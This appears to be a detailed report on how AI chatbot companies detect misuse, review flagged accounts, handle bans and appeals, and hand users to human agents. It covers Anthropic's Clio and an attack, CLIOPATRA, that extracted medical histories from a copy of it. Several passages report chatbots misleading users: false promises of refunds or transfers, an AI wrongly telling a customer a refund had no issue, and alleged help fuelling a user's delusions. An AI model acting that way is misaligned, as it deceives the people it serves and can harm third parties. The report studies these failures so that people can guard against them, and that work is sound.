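| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Equivalent among 2 million users |
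|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts | 3,000 |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 1,400 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 3,000 |

If the share for suicidal planning still holds among 1.2 billion users, 1.8 million people show signs of it in a week. The estimates are based on conversations rather than diagnoses, and some users appear in more than one category. OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures rare conversations can change the results significantly. A health app may well have higher rates, since many people use it because something is wrong.

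A detector's precision rises with the prevalence of what it looks for. With the same recall of 90% and false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector for suicidal planning in the health app would produce 2,700 true flags and about 2,000 false ones a week. Its precision would be 57%, compared with 0.9% for planned violence. But reviewing about 4,700 flags a week at ten minutes each would take 20 reviewers, so the company can't make these users wait for help until a person has read the conversation.

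The same figures show why counting flags is a poor way to measure prevalence. The detector flags 0.235% of users when the true share is 0.15%. To correct for this, the company can subtract the false positive rate from the share it flagged, and divide the result by the recall minus the false positive rate:

prevalence = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

Here the formula gives (0.235% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%), or 0.15%. The correction is unreliable for planned violence, where the detector flags 0.1009% of users, almost all of them wrongly. If the company estimated its false positive rate at 0.101% instead of 0.1%, the formula would give a negative prevalence. No company knows its error rates that precisely, so any estimate of violent planning based on flag counts alone deserves suspicion.

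Counts of banned accounts are even less useful for this purpose. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, while Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 for the same months a year earlier. Harmful users probably did not become 16 times as common. The number also depends on how hard the company looks, how many people use the product and how many accounts each abuser opens.

### Looking for patterns without reading conversations

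Detectors find only the kinds of misuse that somebody thought to look for. Staff could discover other kinds by reading conversations at random, but this would be slow and intrusive. Anthropic built Clio to do much of this work without showing anyone the conversations.

Clio first has Claude answer a question about each conversation, such as what the user wants to do, while leaving out private details. Software groups answers with similar meanings. Claude then writes a title and short description for each group, and Clio sorts the groups into broader categories that staff can browse. Before staff see anything, Clio drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes any group whose description still contains private information.

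In a test on almost 20,000 synthetic chats, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private data in the final descriptions. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024, so the health app could analyze 2 million for less than $1,000 at that price. Anthropic used Clio to watch for unexpected problems after it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer, and again before the 2024 US elections. It also uses Clio to check its classifiers. If a model rates a group of conversations as worrying but the classifiers rarely flag them, the classifiers are probably missing misuse. Frequent flags on a group that the model doesn't rate as worrying suggest false alarms.

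When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, however, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check. The results can then be traced to individual accounts, which Anthropic needs in order to ban anyone. Only a small number of authorized staff may see these results. This restriction is the main protection for users in a safety investigation, who have fewer of the safeguards that keep individuals from being identified in Anthropic's research.

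Clio works by finding groups, so it can't find a single person planning an attack. It also can't establish what users intend, what they do after the chat, or how common a harm is. Anthropic warns in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) that the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, sometimes interprets conversations too negatively. For instance, it may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". If Claude must say what went wrong in each conversation and can't answer "nothing", it will find a fault every time. Anthropic recommends classifiers with fixed categories for measuring prevalence.

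Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that such errors are hard to notice because nobody reads the underlying text. The project let three outside research groups each study about 250,000 conversations through the tool. When the results pointed to violations of Anthropic's rules, the company passed the aggregated data to its enforcement staff. A deployer that copies the method should treat each group of conversations as a lead to investigate, and never ban an account only because its conversations appear in one. Anthropic said in 2024 that it took no automatic action based on Clio's groups alone.

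The privacy protections are also disputed. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the synthetic patient chats they targeted. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring countermeasures, but it considers this type of attack very difficult against the real system. Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users in the data from the 2026 project, and they identified none. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not assume a strong enough attacker, and that only mathematical guarantees of privacy, which some other systems offer, would be enough. Their experiment exposed no real users, but it gives a health company good reason to keep its summaries internal and its minimum group size high.

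### The privacy objection

Misuse scanning examines everyone's conversations to find a few harmful ones. In the ChatGPT example, even after two detectors had screened the chats, strangers would read those of 12,000 people a week who were planning nothing. More than a million others would be falsely flagged in a database, at least temporarily. People who know this may stop writing about what troubles them. That would be a serious loss for a health app, because someone with suicidal thoughts may tell the app before telling anyone else.

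Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) describes the arrest in Florida of a woman who treated Claude like a diary. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's systems flagged alleged threats against a sheriff's office, and the case went to human review and then to law enforcement. Anthropic had not confirmed this when the article appeared in October. Critics see the case as an arrest over private thoughts, while supporters think the system did its job if the threats were real. The report of a flag doesn't settle which of them is right.

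Stored text can also be used for purposes other than safety. *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (TechSpot, 2026) warns that chats may become evidence in legal cases. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to show that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to help improve OpenAI's models. Users have little way of knowing whether someone is reading their conversation to detect misuse or for another reason. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Europe's top court has made the company that collects the data responsible for informing users.

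OpenAI replies that software searches conversations first and that trained reviewers see only what it flags. The reviewers have limited access, work in secure systems, and must keep what they read confidential. OpenAI says it tries to balance safety against privacy and other civil liberties. Monitoring may also be the only protection for a person whom a user threatens, and that person has no say in how private the conversation is.

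This reply is convincing for serious, narrowly defined harms, as long as the company keeps false flags low. Few people would object to hash matching for images of child abuse. The reply is much less convincing for broad categories such as "concerning" behavior, where most of the people flagged will have done nothing wrong, or when the company uses the same stored chats for training or advertising. Its strength also depends on whether scanning prevents harm, which the numbers of bans and reports don't measure.

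The health app's company can weaken the objection without giving up detection. It can scan for a short list of named harms, and tell users before their first message that software checks their chats and that staff may read the ones it flags. It can keep safety records out of training and delete them on a fixed schedule. Where the risk is in the product's answers, it can follow Akpinar and colleagues, who score the chatbot's replies rather than users' messages, partly to protect privacy. Scoring replies protects users only partly, because a reply about someone's sleeping tablets often repeats what that person has just confided.

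## Reviewing flagged accounts, imposing penalties and hearing appeals

A reviewer who receives a flag has to work out what the user was doing and how the company should respond. Suppose the health app's software flags the message "Will she taste this if I crush it into her drink?" from a user who has been asking about a sedative. He may be planning to drug someone, or he may be looking after a mother with dementia who spits out her tablets.

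### From the flag to a decision

If sixty flags are waiting and each takes ten minutes to read, a single reviewer needs ten hours to read them all, and one who takes them in order of arrival may reach the sedative message last. The company should therefore sort flags by how soon the harm could happen, how serious it would be and whether anyone could undo it. The classifier's score is a poor guide to this because it measures how confident the software is, not how bad the harm would be. A reviewer should read a possible poisoning with a score of 0.6 the same day, even if a spam account with a score of 0.95 has to wait until the next.

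Until someone reviews the flag, the app can withhold answers about sedatives from this user. A mistaken restriction would do him little harm, so the company needs much less evidence for it than for a ban.

The reviewer then reads the surrounding conversation. If the user wrote last week about his mother's diagnosis, the reviewer dismisses the flag, and the app can advise him to ask her doctor or pharmacist before hiding medicine in food or drink. If he wrote about a date on Friday and asked how quickly the drug works, the reviewer closes the account and escalates the case. If there is only one message, the reviewer can't know what he intends, and should keep the limit and look again after the next few conversations.

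Escalated cases need more time and expertise. OpenAI escalates only the small share of cases with signs of serious real-world harm, and its staff assess the overall risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI decides separately whether to tell the police, using a higher standard of evidence.

The reviewer should always record the rule applied, the messages at issue and the reason for the decision. Without that record, whoever hears an appeal has to review the case from the beginning or trust the first decision.

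### What reviewers see and who they are

OpenAI limits reviewers' access to user information, but it hasn't published exactly what they see. The health app could first show a reviewer the flagged exchange without the user's name, then the rest of the conversation, and require the reviewer to enter a reason before opening older chats. A manager could check a sample of those reasons each week, since a reviewer could misuse this access to look up a neighbor's medical questions.

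The reviewers' training is slightly better documented. In a report covering 2024, OpenAI wrote that violations that can lead to someone losing an account are typically identified in manual review by agents trained on its usage policies. Internal experts regularly check the agents' decisions and retrain them when a pattern of errors appears. OpenAI and Anthropic have published little about how many people do this work, whether contractors employ them or what support they get. Working conditions matter for accuracy as well as for the reviewers, because someone who has spent six hours reading about child abuse will probably judge the next case less carefully. The health app's company should limit daily hours on the worst material and pay for counseling.

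### Warnings, limits and bans

Besides punishing a user, each penalty changes what they can do next, and the best choice depends on why they broke the rule.

A warning works for people who didn't know the rule or didn't think anyone enforced it, and a mistaken one does little damage. OpenAI's software keeps a history of each account's violations and automatically warns users that they may lose their accounts. Anthropic also warns consumers whose prompts it believes break its rules. Its warnings to API customers depend on how much violating traffic the whole account produces, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*. However, a determined abuser can learn from a warning which attempts the company noticed.

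Limits leave the account open but remove what made it harmful. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) includes restrictions on sharing content and on the visibility of GPTs, which are customized versions of ChatGPT that users can publish. Throttling, which caps how much an account can use the product, works when the harm depends on volume, as with a scammer who sends 3,000 messages a day and would get little done with 50. It does not stop a user who needs only one answer, such as a poisoner.

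Staff can suspend an account to give themselves time to investigate, and ban it when restricting its use would not be enough. OpenAI closes accounts for egregious violations, such as uploading child sexual abuse material, and for repeated lesser violations.

Systems that count violations should let them expire. Suppose the health app closes any account after three strikes, issues strikes automatically and wrongly gives one for 0.1% of harmless conversations. A nurse who has 500 conversations a year has about a 1.4% chance of getting three false strikes in that time. If strikes never expire, the chance after four years is about 32%. These figures assume that the errors are independent, and a nurse who keeps asking about overdoses would probably face a higher risk. Having a person confirm each strike, as OpenAI typically does, removes most of the problem.

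### When a ban makes things worse

A banned person can open another account or move to another product. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

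Bans still have some use in such cases because replacing accounts takes time and money. But a quick ban can warn the rest of a network before investigators have found the other accounts. Leaving one account open for a day under close watch may be worthwhile for a scam, but not when the next answer could help someone hurt a person.

To keep banned users from returning, companies look for signs that a new account belongs to one of them. Anthropic has also begun asking some users to prove their identity, partly to enforce its policies, according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. Identity checks will stop many casual offenders, but organized criminals can use other people's documents, and honest users have to hand over their own. A sensible compromise is to ask for identification only when a new account resembles a banned one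 or wants access to a risky feature.

Bans are most dangerous when the user is both a threat and in distress. A man who writes that he wants to kill his brother and then himself may have told nobody else. Closing his account stops the app from helping him plan, but it also ends the company's only contact with him, and he may turn to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. The health app can instead limit him to a restricted mode that offers crisis support while staff escalate the case. If it does ban him, the screen he sees at his next login should show crisis lines and the emergency number. Anthropic already shows banned users a screen at login where they can appeal, delete the account and usually export their data.

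### What investigations add to flags

A flag usually starts with something a user typed, but an investigation can also start with a tip from outside the company. A tip from WhatsApp led OpenAI to a network of accounts, probably in Cambodia, running romance, investment and gambling scams. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that the company banned the network and shared what it learned with other companies and the authorities.

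Much of what scammers type looks innocent. In one scheme, people posing as lawyers offered to recover money that victims had already lost to fraud, and they used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages. OpenAI's investigators found no sign that the supposed firms had licenses, and some of their street addresses didn't seem to exist, but a classifier could not have detected either problem from the translation requests.

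OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes an investigation that went further outside the product. The investigators matched text and cartoons from ChatGPT to posts on X, then found more X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. None of those accounts seemed to have posted text from ChatGPT, so scanning chats would not have found them. OpenAI connected them to the operation because they reposted its material and joined in on the same post within hours. It judged that the campaign had reached almost no real audience, and said it couldn't determine exactly who the operators worked for.

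Some users in the Cambodian scam network wrote about debts, detention and escape attempts, which suggests that some of the scammers were victims of trafficking. OpenAI couldn't determine any individual's situation. A reviewer who sees messages like these should escalate them, because closing the account doesn't help someone who is being held captive.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) has the largest body of data, covering 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and investigators both helped find them. The paper summarizes each account's activity, matches it to a standard catalog of attack techniques and scores the account from 0 to 100. An account can get up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and evasion, up to 35 for how much the model and interface could help, and up to 30 for actual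 or possible damage.

The number of techniques an account used was a weak guide to its risk score, with a correlation of only 0.27. A group that ran an espionage campaign scored 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts used. Unlike those accounts, it had software that let Claude carry out long stretches of the attack by itself. Another warning sign was lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from one compromised computer to others on the same network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all the accounts studied. Sorting a review queue by the number of flags would therefore put some of the most dangerous accounts in the middle. Anthropic has since expanded its classifiers and probes to look for the techniques associated with high scores.

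The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. The study included only banned accounts with enough detail to analyze, 832 in total, so it can't show how often Anthropic bans innocent security researchers. Anthropic's own classifiers also supplied part of the score, so it is not a fully independent measure.

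Company threat reports have the same limitation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, across seven areas of harm. These case studies are good evidence of what investigators can find, but they don't show how much investigators miss.

### What Anthropic's appeal figures show

Anthropic's figures for late 2024, early 2025, late 2025 and early 2026 together cover two years of bans and appeals. The percentages are calculated from the company's rounded numbers.

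| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

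Some appeals probably concern bans from the previous period, so the rates are approximate.

The low reversal rates up to 2025 could mean either that Anthropic rarely banned anyone by mistake or that its appeals rarely caught the mistakes. Two companies could each receive 4,000 appeals and publish the same 4% reversal rate, even if one missed far more mistakes. Careful reviewers at the first might clear 160 of the 200 innocent people who appealed, while rushed reviewers at the second cleared only 160 of 1,600.

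To tell the difference, each company could have new reviewers decide 200 of the rejected appeals again without seeing the earlier decision. If these reviewers made no mistakes, the careful company would find about 2 errors and the rushed one about 75. Each company should also check bans that nobody appealed, which are the vast majority. Many belong to spammers who have moved on, but some people won't know they can appeal or won't expect an answer. If only 1% of Anthropic's unappealed bans in early 2026 were wrong, that would be about 110,000 accounts.

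The jump to 10.6% is harder to interpret. Bans rose about eightfold in half a year and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have become more willing to correct them, and the figures don't distinguish between these explanations. Software probably makes most of the decisions, since reading 11.4 million cases in six months, at ten minutes each, would take about 1,800 full-time reviewers.

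Social media offers a rough comparison. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms in the EU overturned around 30% of the 165 million decisions users contested through the platforms' own systems. For the second half of 2025, *DSA appeals* (Maynard) calculates an overturn rate of 39.1% among complaints with a disclosed outcome. These figures cover removed posts and reduced visibility as well as account bans, so they aren't a target for Anthropic, but they show that a company can find a very large number of errors once people have an easy way to complain.

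*Public Data. Public Sources*, a page from the No AI Lockout campaign, notes that OpenAI publishes no comparable table of bans and appeals. OpenAI's EU data can't easily fill the gap because the company counts warnings under suspension of the service, as its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains. A reader could therefore mistake a large number of warnings for a large number of lost accounts.

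### Mistaken bans and mistaken reversals

Anthropic's 42,000 reversals are the best evidence of wrongful bans at scale, although some may have been second chances rather than corrections. Individual cases are harder to check because usually only the user's side is public. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a blog post, discusses reports of whole companies losing access to Claude. That is weak evidence about any one company, but Anthropic confirms on its help page that it sometimes pauses an organization for unusual activity even when a member's own account is in good standing. Members can click a button to request a review. An individual has to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, which could be a problem if a hacker has taken over the account. Anthropic also warns on the page that replies are currently slower than normal.

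OpenAI accepts appeals by email or through its support service. In its report covering 2024, the company said a person reviews appeals against account terminations. In *UK Online Safety Act*, OpenAI gives a target of 10 business days for most reviews of reports, appeals and complaints, which is a long wait for someone who uses the product at work.

An appeal can also restore an account that should have stayed banned. A woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT fed her former partner's delusions and helped him write false clinical reports about her. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, she says in her complaint that OpenAI's software flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated it. The next day, a safety team member allegedly reviewed the account, which contained the names of people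 he was targeting, and decided that the suspension was a mistake. Gadget Review's *A Judge Cut One Man Off From ChatGPT* adds that OpenAI first upheld the ban on appeal, then reversed it and apologized.

These are allegations, and the weapons flag may well have been wrong, but that wouldn't make the account safe to restore. Whoever hears an appeal should check whether the account broke any serious rule, not just whether the original label was right. For the most serious categories, the health app should require two people to agree before restoring an account.

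eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions* reports that Doe also asked the court to make OpenAI prevent the man from opening new accounts and tell her if he tried. A judge ordered the account to stay blocked. Gadget Review objects that courts are now cutting people off from private services without hearing from them or considering their speech rights. The objection has some merit, but a short emergency block followed by a hearing would largely address it.

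### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates online intermediaries and gives users some rights when a company restricts their accounts. The law's classification of a chatbot service determines how many of these rights apply. The table summarizes the main duties in the text reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022).

| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
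|---|---|---|
| 14 | All intermediary services | Enforce the terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to users' fundamental rights |
| 17 | Hosting services, which store users' content | Give clear and specific reasons for a restriction, including the facts, the rule, any use of automation and how to challenge it |
| 20 | Online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public | Accept free electronic complaints for at least six months; have qualified staff supervise the decisions and not leave them to software alone |
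| 21 | Online platforms | Let users take the dispute to a certified independent body, whose decision isn't binding |

Small companies are generally exempt from Articles 20 and 21. Article 17 doesn't cover deceptive high-volume commercial content, so a company doesn't have to explain its decisions to spammers.

The right to appeal under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act probably doesn't cover a ban based only on private prompts, because private chats aren't shared with the public. Someone banned for what they published in OpenAI's GPT Store has a stronger claim. OpenAI says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, and Anthropic says the act covers only some aspects of the Claude app. Article 17, which requires companies to give reasons for a ban, may cover more cases because chat apps store what users type, but that depends on whether private chat counts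 as hosting. In its general policy, OpenAI says only that it "may" notify users and give reasons.

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" but classed Reddit and Roblox as platforms because their users share content publicly. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that it remains open whether the chat function will ever be designated in its own right. The designation gives banned users no new right of appeal. It also does not require OpenAI to disclose how many reviewers it has, because the Digital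 Services Act's rule on reporting moderation staff applies to very large platforms, not search engines.

Even users with a clear right to an independent review may not get a useful one. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), from one of the certified bodies, says that in the vast majority of account suspension cases, platforms can't or won't provide the content the centre needs to review their decisions. Chatbot conversations are private, and the company may already have deleted them. Companies should keep the messages behind a ban until the appeal deadline has passed, and let the user agree to share them with the reviewing body.

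The health app's company can give everyone the stronger rights without much extra work. If it bans 100 accounts a week and people appeal at the same rate as Anthropic's users, it will receive three or four appeals a week, or about two hours of work at half an hour each. Its notice to the man with the sedative could read: "We closed your account because on December 2 you asked how to give someone a sedative without her knowledge. Software flagged the message and a trained reviewer read it. You can appeal for free until June 4, and a different person will decide." The notice gives him enough information to contest the decision, but doesn't mention the classifier's threshold or the other messages that revealed his intent.

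## Passing a user from the chatbot to a human agent

Most users who need a member of staff have broken no rule. An airline passenger has to correct the name on a ticket, or a bank customer's card has stopped working abroad, and the chatbot can't solve the problem. The company has to decide when to transfer such a conversation to a person and what that person should know when it arrives. (Users in danger need a faster route and specially trained staff.)

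Some replies look like a handoff but aren't one. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into automated checks, counts a reply as an escalation only if it transfers the user to a live agent, opens a ticket for a human specialist, tells the user that a human will contact them, or links directly to a live chat. Apologizing or giving a phone number or help page doesn't count. A company measuring how often its chatbot connects people with staff should use an equally strict definition.

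### When to transfer a conversation

The simplest reason to transfer a user to a human agent is that the user asks. Users often know something the chatbot doesn't, such as that they have already tried its suggestion. Some people ask for a person out of habit, before describing a problem the chatbot could fix in seconds, so the chatbot can reasonably offer to try first. If the user asks again, it should transfer them.

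Many people never ask for a human agent. They rephrase the question a few times and leave, so the software should also count failures and offer an agent after, say, two unsuccessful attempts at the same problem. It should do this even if the chatbot performs well on average. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) cites research in which voice-based AI reduced complaints at a call center, but speech recognition failures increased both complaints and demand for human service.

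A human agent should confirm any action that is expensive or hard to undo, such as making a large bank transfer or deleting an account, even when the conversation is going well. Because this trigger depends on the action, it works even when the user and the chatbot are both confident and wrong. But it sends staff a lot of easy cases unless the company sets a limit, for example by letting the chatbot refund up to $50 on its own.

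The chatbot should pass a user who disputes a decision to an agent who can make an exception. The chatbot has probably applied the company's rule as written, and will do so again however often the user objects. An agent who can only repeat the rule makes the user wait for the same answer.

The last common trigger is low model confidence. It is easy to add and can catch problems nobody listed in advance, but it misses too many cases to be the only trigger.

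### Why a model's confidence is a weak trigger

A model generates a confidence estimate, such as "90% sure", in much the same way as the rest of its reply, so the estimate can be high even when the model has misread the question or relied on an outdated help page. The passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot misled about bereavement fares needed a safeguard that didn't depend on the chatbot detecting its own mistake.

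Suppose a shop's chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. It flags 60 answers as uncertain, and 20 of those are wrong. A flag is a good reason to transfer a conversation to a human agent, since a third of the flagged answers are wrong compared with about 3% of the rest. But if the shop transfers only the flagged conversations, the other 30 wrong answers still reach customers, so the lack of a flag is a poor reason not to transfer.

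*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Airbnb's support assistant uses separate detectors to look for safety-sensitive messages and send them to staff, regardless of the main model's output. Airbnb set the safety detector's threshold to catch as many cases as possible, accepting more false alarms. Identity checks also go to staff, and users can ask for a person at any point. These safeguards are necessary because the main model makes mistakes. For example, given a vague request like "I need to change my trip", it may apply the wrong policy instead of asking what the user means.

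### What the user and the agent need to know

The option to reach a person should stay visible throughout the chat. Once the user chooses it, the app should state the expected wait and offer a callback if the wait is long. If nobody is available, the app should say so and give a time: "Our staff are back at 8 a.m. Your case number is 4471, and someone will write to you by noon." If the app falsely promises at 2 a.m. that an agent will be there shortly, the user may stay up waiting.

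The agent needs the transcript and a short summary of what the user wants, what the chatbot has tried, what it has promised and what remains unsolved. Each line of the summary should link to the message it came from, so the agent can check it in seconds. The agent can then open by stating the problem in one sentence and asking whether that is correct, so the user does not have to repeat the whole story.

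A summary can be accurate and still leave out the problem. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a chat from Alibaba's shopping platform, Taobao, in which a customer had paid 653 and got back only 598. The AI system replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no issue. A human worker took over, found a service fee that the refund hadn't covered, and arranged to return it. If the summary had read "Customer asked about a refund; refund confirmed", the worker might never have looked for the missing 55. Airbnb had a similar problem when one of its models handed work to another. Passing on only the cited passages made the handover shorter but lost details such as why an action was unavailable.

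Someone who disputes a subscription charge in a health app may have discussed a miscarriage with the chatbot an hour earlier, and the billing agent doesn't need to read that. The app should pass on only the messages about the charge, and ask the user before sharing anything else.

### How handoffs fail

The best-known failure is the loop, in which the user asks for a person and gets another menu. Companies encourage loops when they judge a chatbot by the share of conversations that end without a human, because a customer who gives up counts as a success. A better measure is whether the customer comes back about the same problem, but it needs a comparison group because people also come back after talking to humans. On Taobao, 43% of chats led to another contact within seven days, and human workers handled nearly all of those chats.

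In another failure, the chatbot offers a transfer that never happens. A language model can write "an agent can help" even when no software has alerted an agent. To prevent this, Airbnb now uses two models. One decides whether to transfer the user and starts any transfer by calling a software tool. The other, smaller model writes the reply and can't start a transfer.

Airbnb tested the whole redesign on 2,674 randomly assigned users. Replies that offered a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, while the share of handoffs to staff hardly changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%. Many of the old offers had apparently not resulted in a handoff. Replies that transferred a user on request also fell, from 5.60% to 3.08%. Zhao and colleagues take the steady overall rate as evidence that users kept their access to staff. That is plausible, but the test was small, and the overall rate can't show whether the people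 who most needed help reached staff.

The redesign did not reduce false promises, such as a refund by Friday that staff can't deliver. Airbnb's classifiers flagged 1.2% of replies for false promises under both designs. At that rate, a chatbot that sends 100,000 replies a day would make 1,200 doubtful promises a day. A company should forbid its chatbot to state any outcome or deadline that another system hasn't confirmed, and show the human agent every promise the chatbot has already made.

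### What Alibaba's experiment found

The most detailed recent evidence on handoffs comes from the same Alibaba study. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 randomly assigned workers supervised an AI system that handled standard requests, while 345 others worked without it. Standard requests made up about 6% of the 680,676 chats. The AI system shortened these chats by about a sixth and had no clear effect on how often customers came back, but ratings fell by 0.41 points out of 5. In the remaining chats, which the supervising workers handled themselves, ratings rose by 0.09 points, perhaps because the workers had more attention to spare.

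Wang and colleagues then took 11,069 chats that the AI system had started and matched each to a similar chat that a human had handled from the beginning.

| Who finished the chat | Share of chats | Customers who came back within 7 days | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker, after software detected a request beyond the AI's abilities | 44.1% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| A worker, after software detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | 6 percentage points more | 0.93 lower |
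| A worker who stepped in before any alert | 12.3% | 3.2 points fewer (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| The AI system alone | 35.0% | No clear difference | 0.86 lower |

Workers who took over from the AI system for technical reasons did as well as those who had handled the whole chat. They did much worse when customers were already frustrated, sending fewer messages and taking less initiative, possibly because they thought the conversation was beyond saving.

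The table probably overstates the harm done by a late transfer. The researchers matched chats on how they began, including the customer's first message, but a chat entered the frustrated group only because it went badly later. Many of the human-handled chats it was compared with will have gone smoothly. Workers also chose which chats to enter early, and may have picked the ones they could fix. The experiment is good evidence of the AI system's overall effect, but weaker evidence of how much an earlier transfer would have helped. The system also dates from 2024, and current models may frustrate fewer people.

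Even so, a company loses little by acting on the finding. It can offer a human agent as soon as a user shows irritation, and stop paying agents purely by the number of chats they handle. Alibaba appears to have paid its workers that way for standard requests, which gave them little reason to spend ten minutes on an angry customer.

### Klarna's change of course

Klarna, the Swedish payments company, is the usual example of a business that automated too much. Its assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two thirds of the company's chats, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Klarna, which said the assistant did the work of 700 employees, stopped hiring for more than a year. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the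 result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes the company's trial of remote agents who choose their own hours, and its promise that customers could always reach a human.

Klarna kept automating but decided that customers needed a way to reach a human agent. This is a good argument for handoffs but a weak one against chatbots. The case doesn't show that replacing staff with AI fails, and the reports give no figures for how far quality fell. *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* (Mousicos, 2025) reports that Siemiatkowski called the change a shift in priorities, not a retreat from AI. Klarna still didn't replace most employees who left, and by early 2026 it estimated that its assistant did the work of more than 850 full-time agents.

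### Laws that give customers a right to a person

Spain has gone furthest, with a customer service law that forbids companies to rely on automated answers alone. BOE's *Ley 10/2025* (2025) contains the full text. Companies have until December 28, 2026 to adapt (El Derecho, *Ley 10/2025 de atención a la clientela*). California's Right to Human Customer Service Act, AB 1609, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent* (Faisal, 2026) explains whom it covers. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) covers New York City's proposal, and *TALK TO A HUMAN OR PAY THE PRICE* (TCPAWorld, 2025) summarizes a federal bill, the Keep Call Centers in America Act.

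| Law | Status on December 5, 2026 | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, Law 10/2025 | In force; adaptation period ends December 28 | Utilities, passenger transport, post, telecoms and finance; other consumer businesses with at least 250 workers, over €50 million in turnover or over €43 million in assets | Offer a person at any point in a chat; answer 95% of such requests within three minutes "on average" |
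| California, AB 1609 | Signed; starts January 1, 2027 | Businesses with over $500 million in annual revenue that use customer service chatbots | Connect the customer within 15 minutes or schedule a callback within one business day; don't present the chatbot as human |
| New York City rule | Proposed in October 2026 | Businesses that use automated customer service | Disclose the system, offer a person, don't keep sending people to menus that don't help |
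| Federal bill | Introduced in July 2025 | Businesses that take customer service calls | Disclose AI or an overseas agent; transfer to a person in the US on request |

The federal bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January.

Spain's time limit is oddly worded because it combines a percentage with an average. If 94 of 100 customers wait one minute and the other six wait half an hour, the average is under three minutes, but only 94% got through within three minutes. Other parts of the law are clearer. A company may not cut customers off because the wait is long, a dissatisfied customer can ask for a supervisor, and the company has to prove that it complied.

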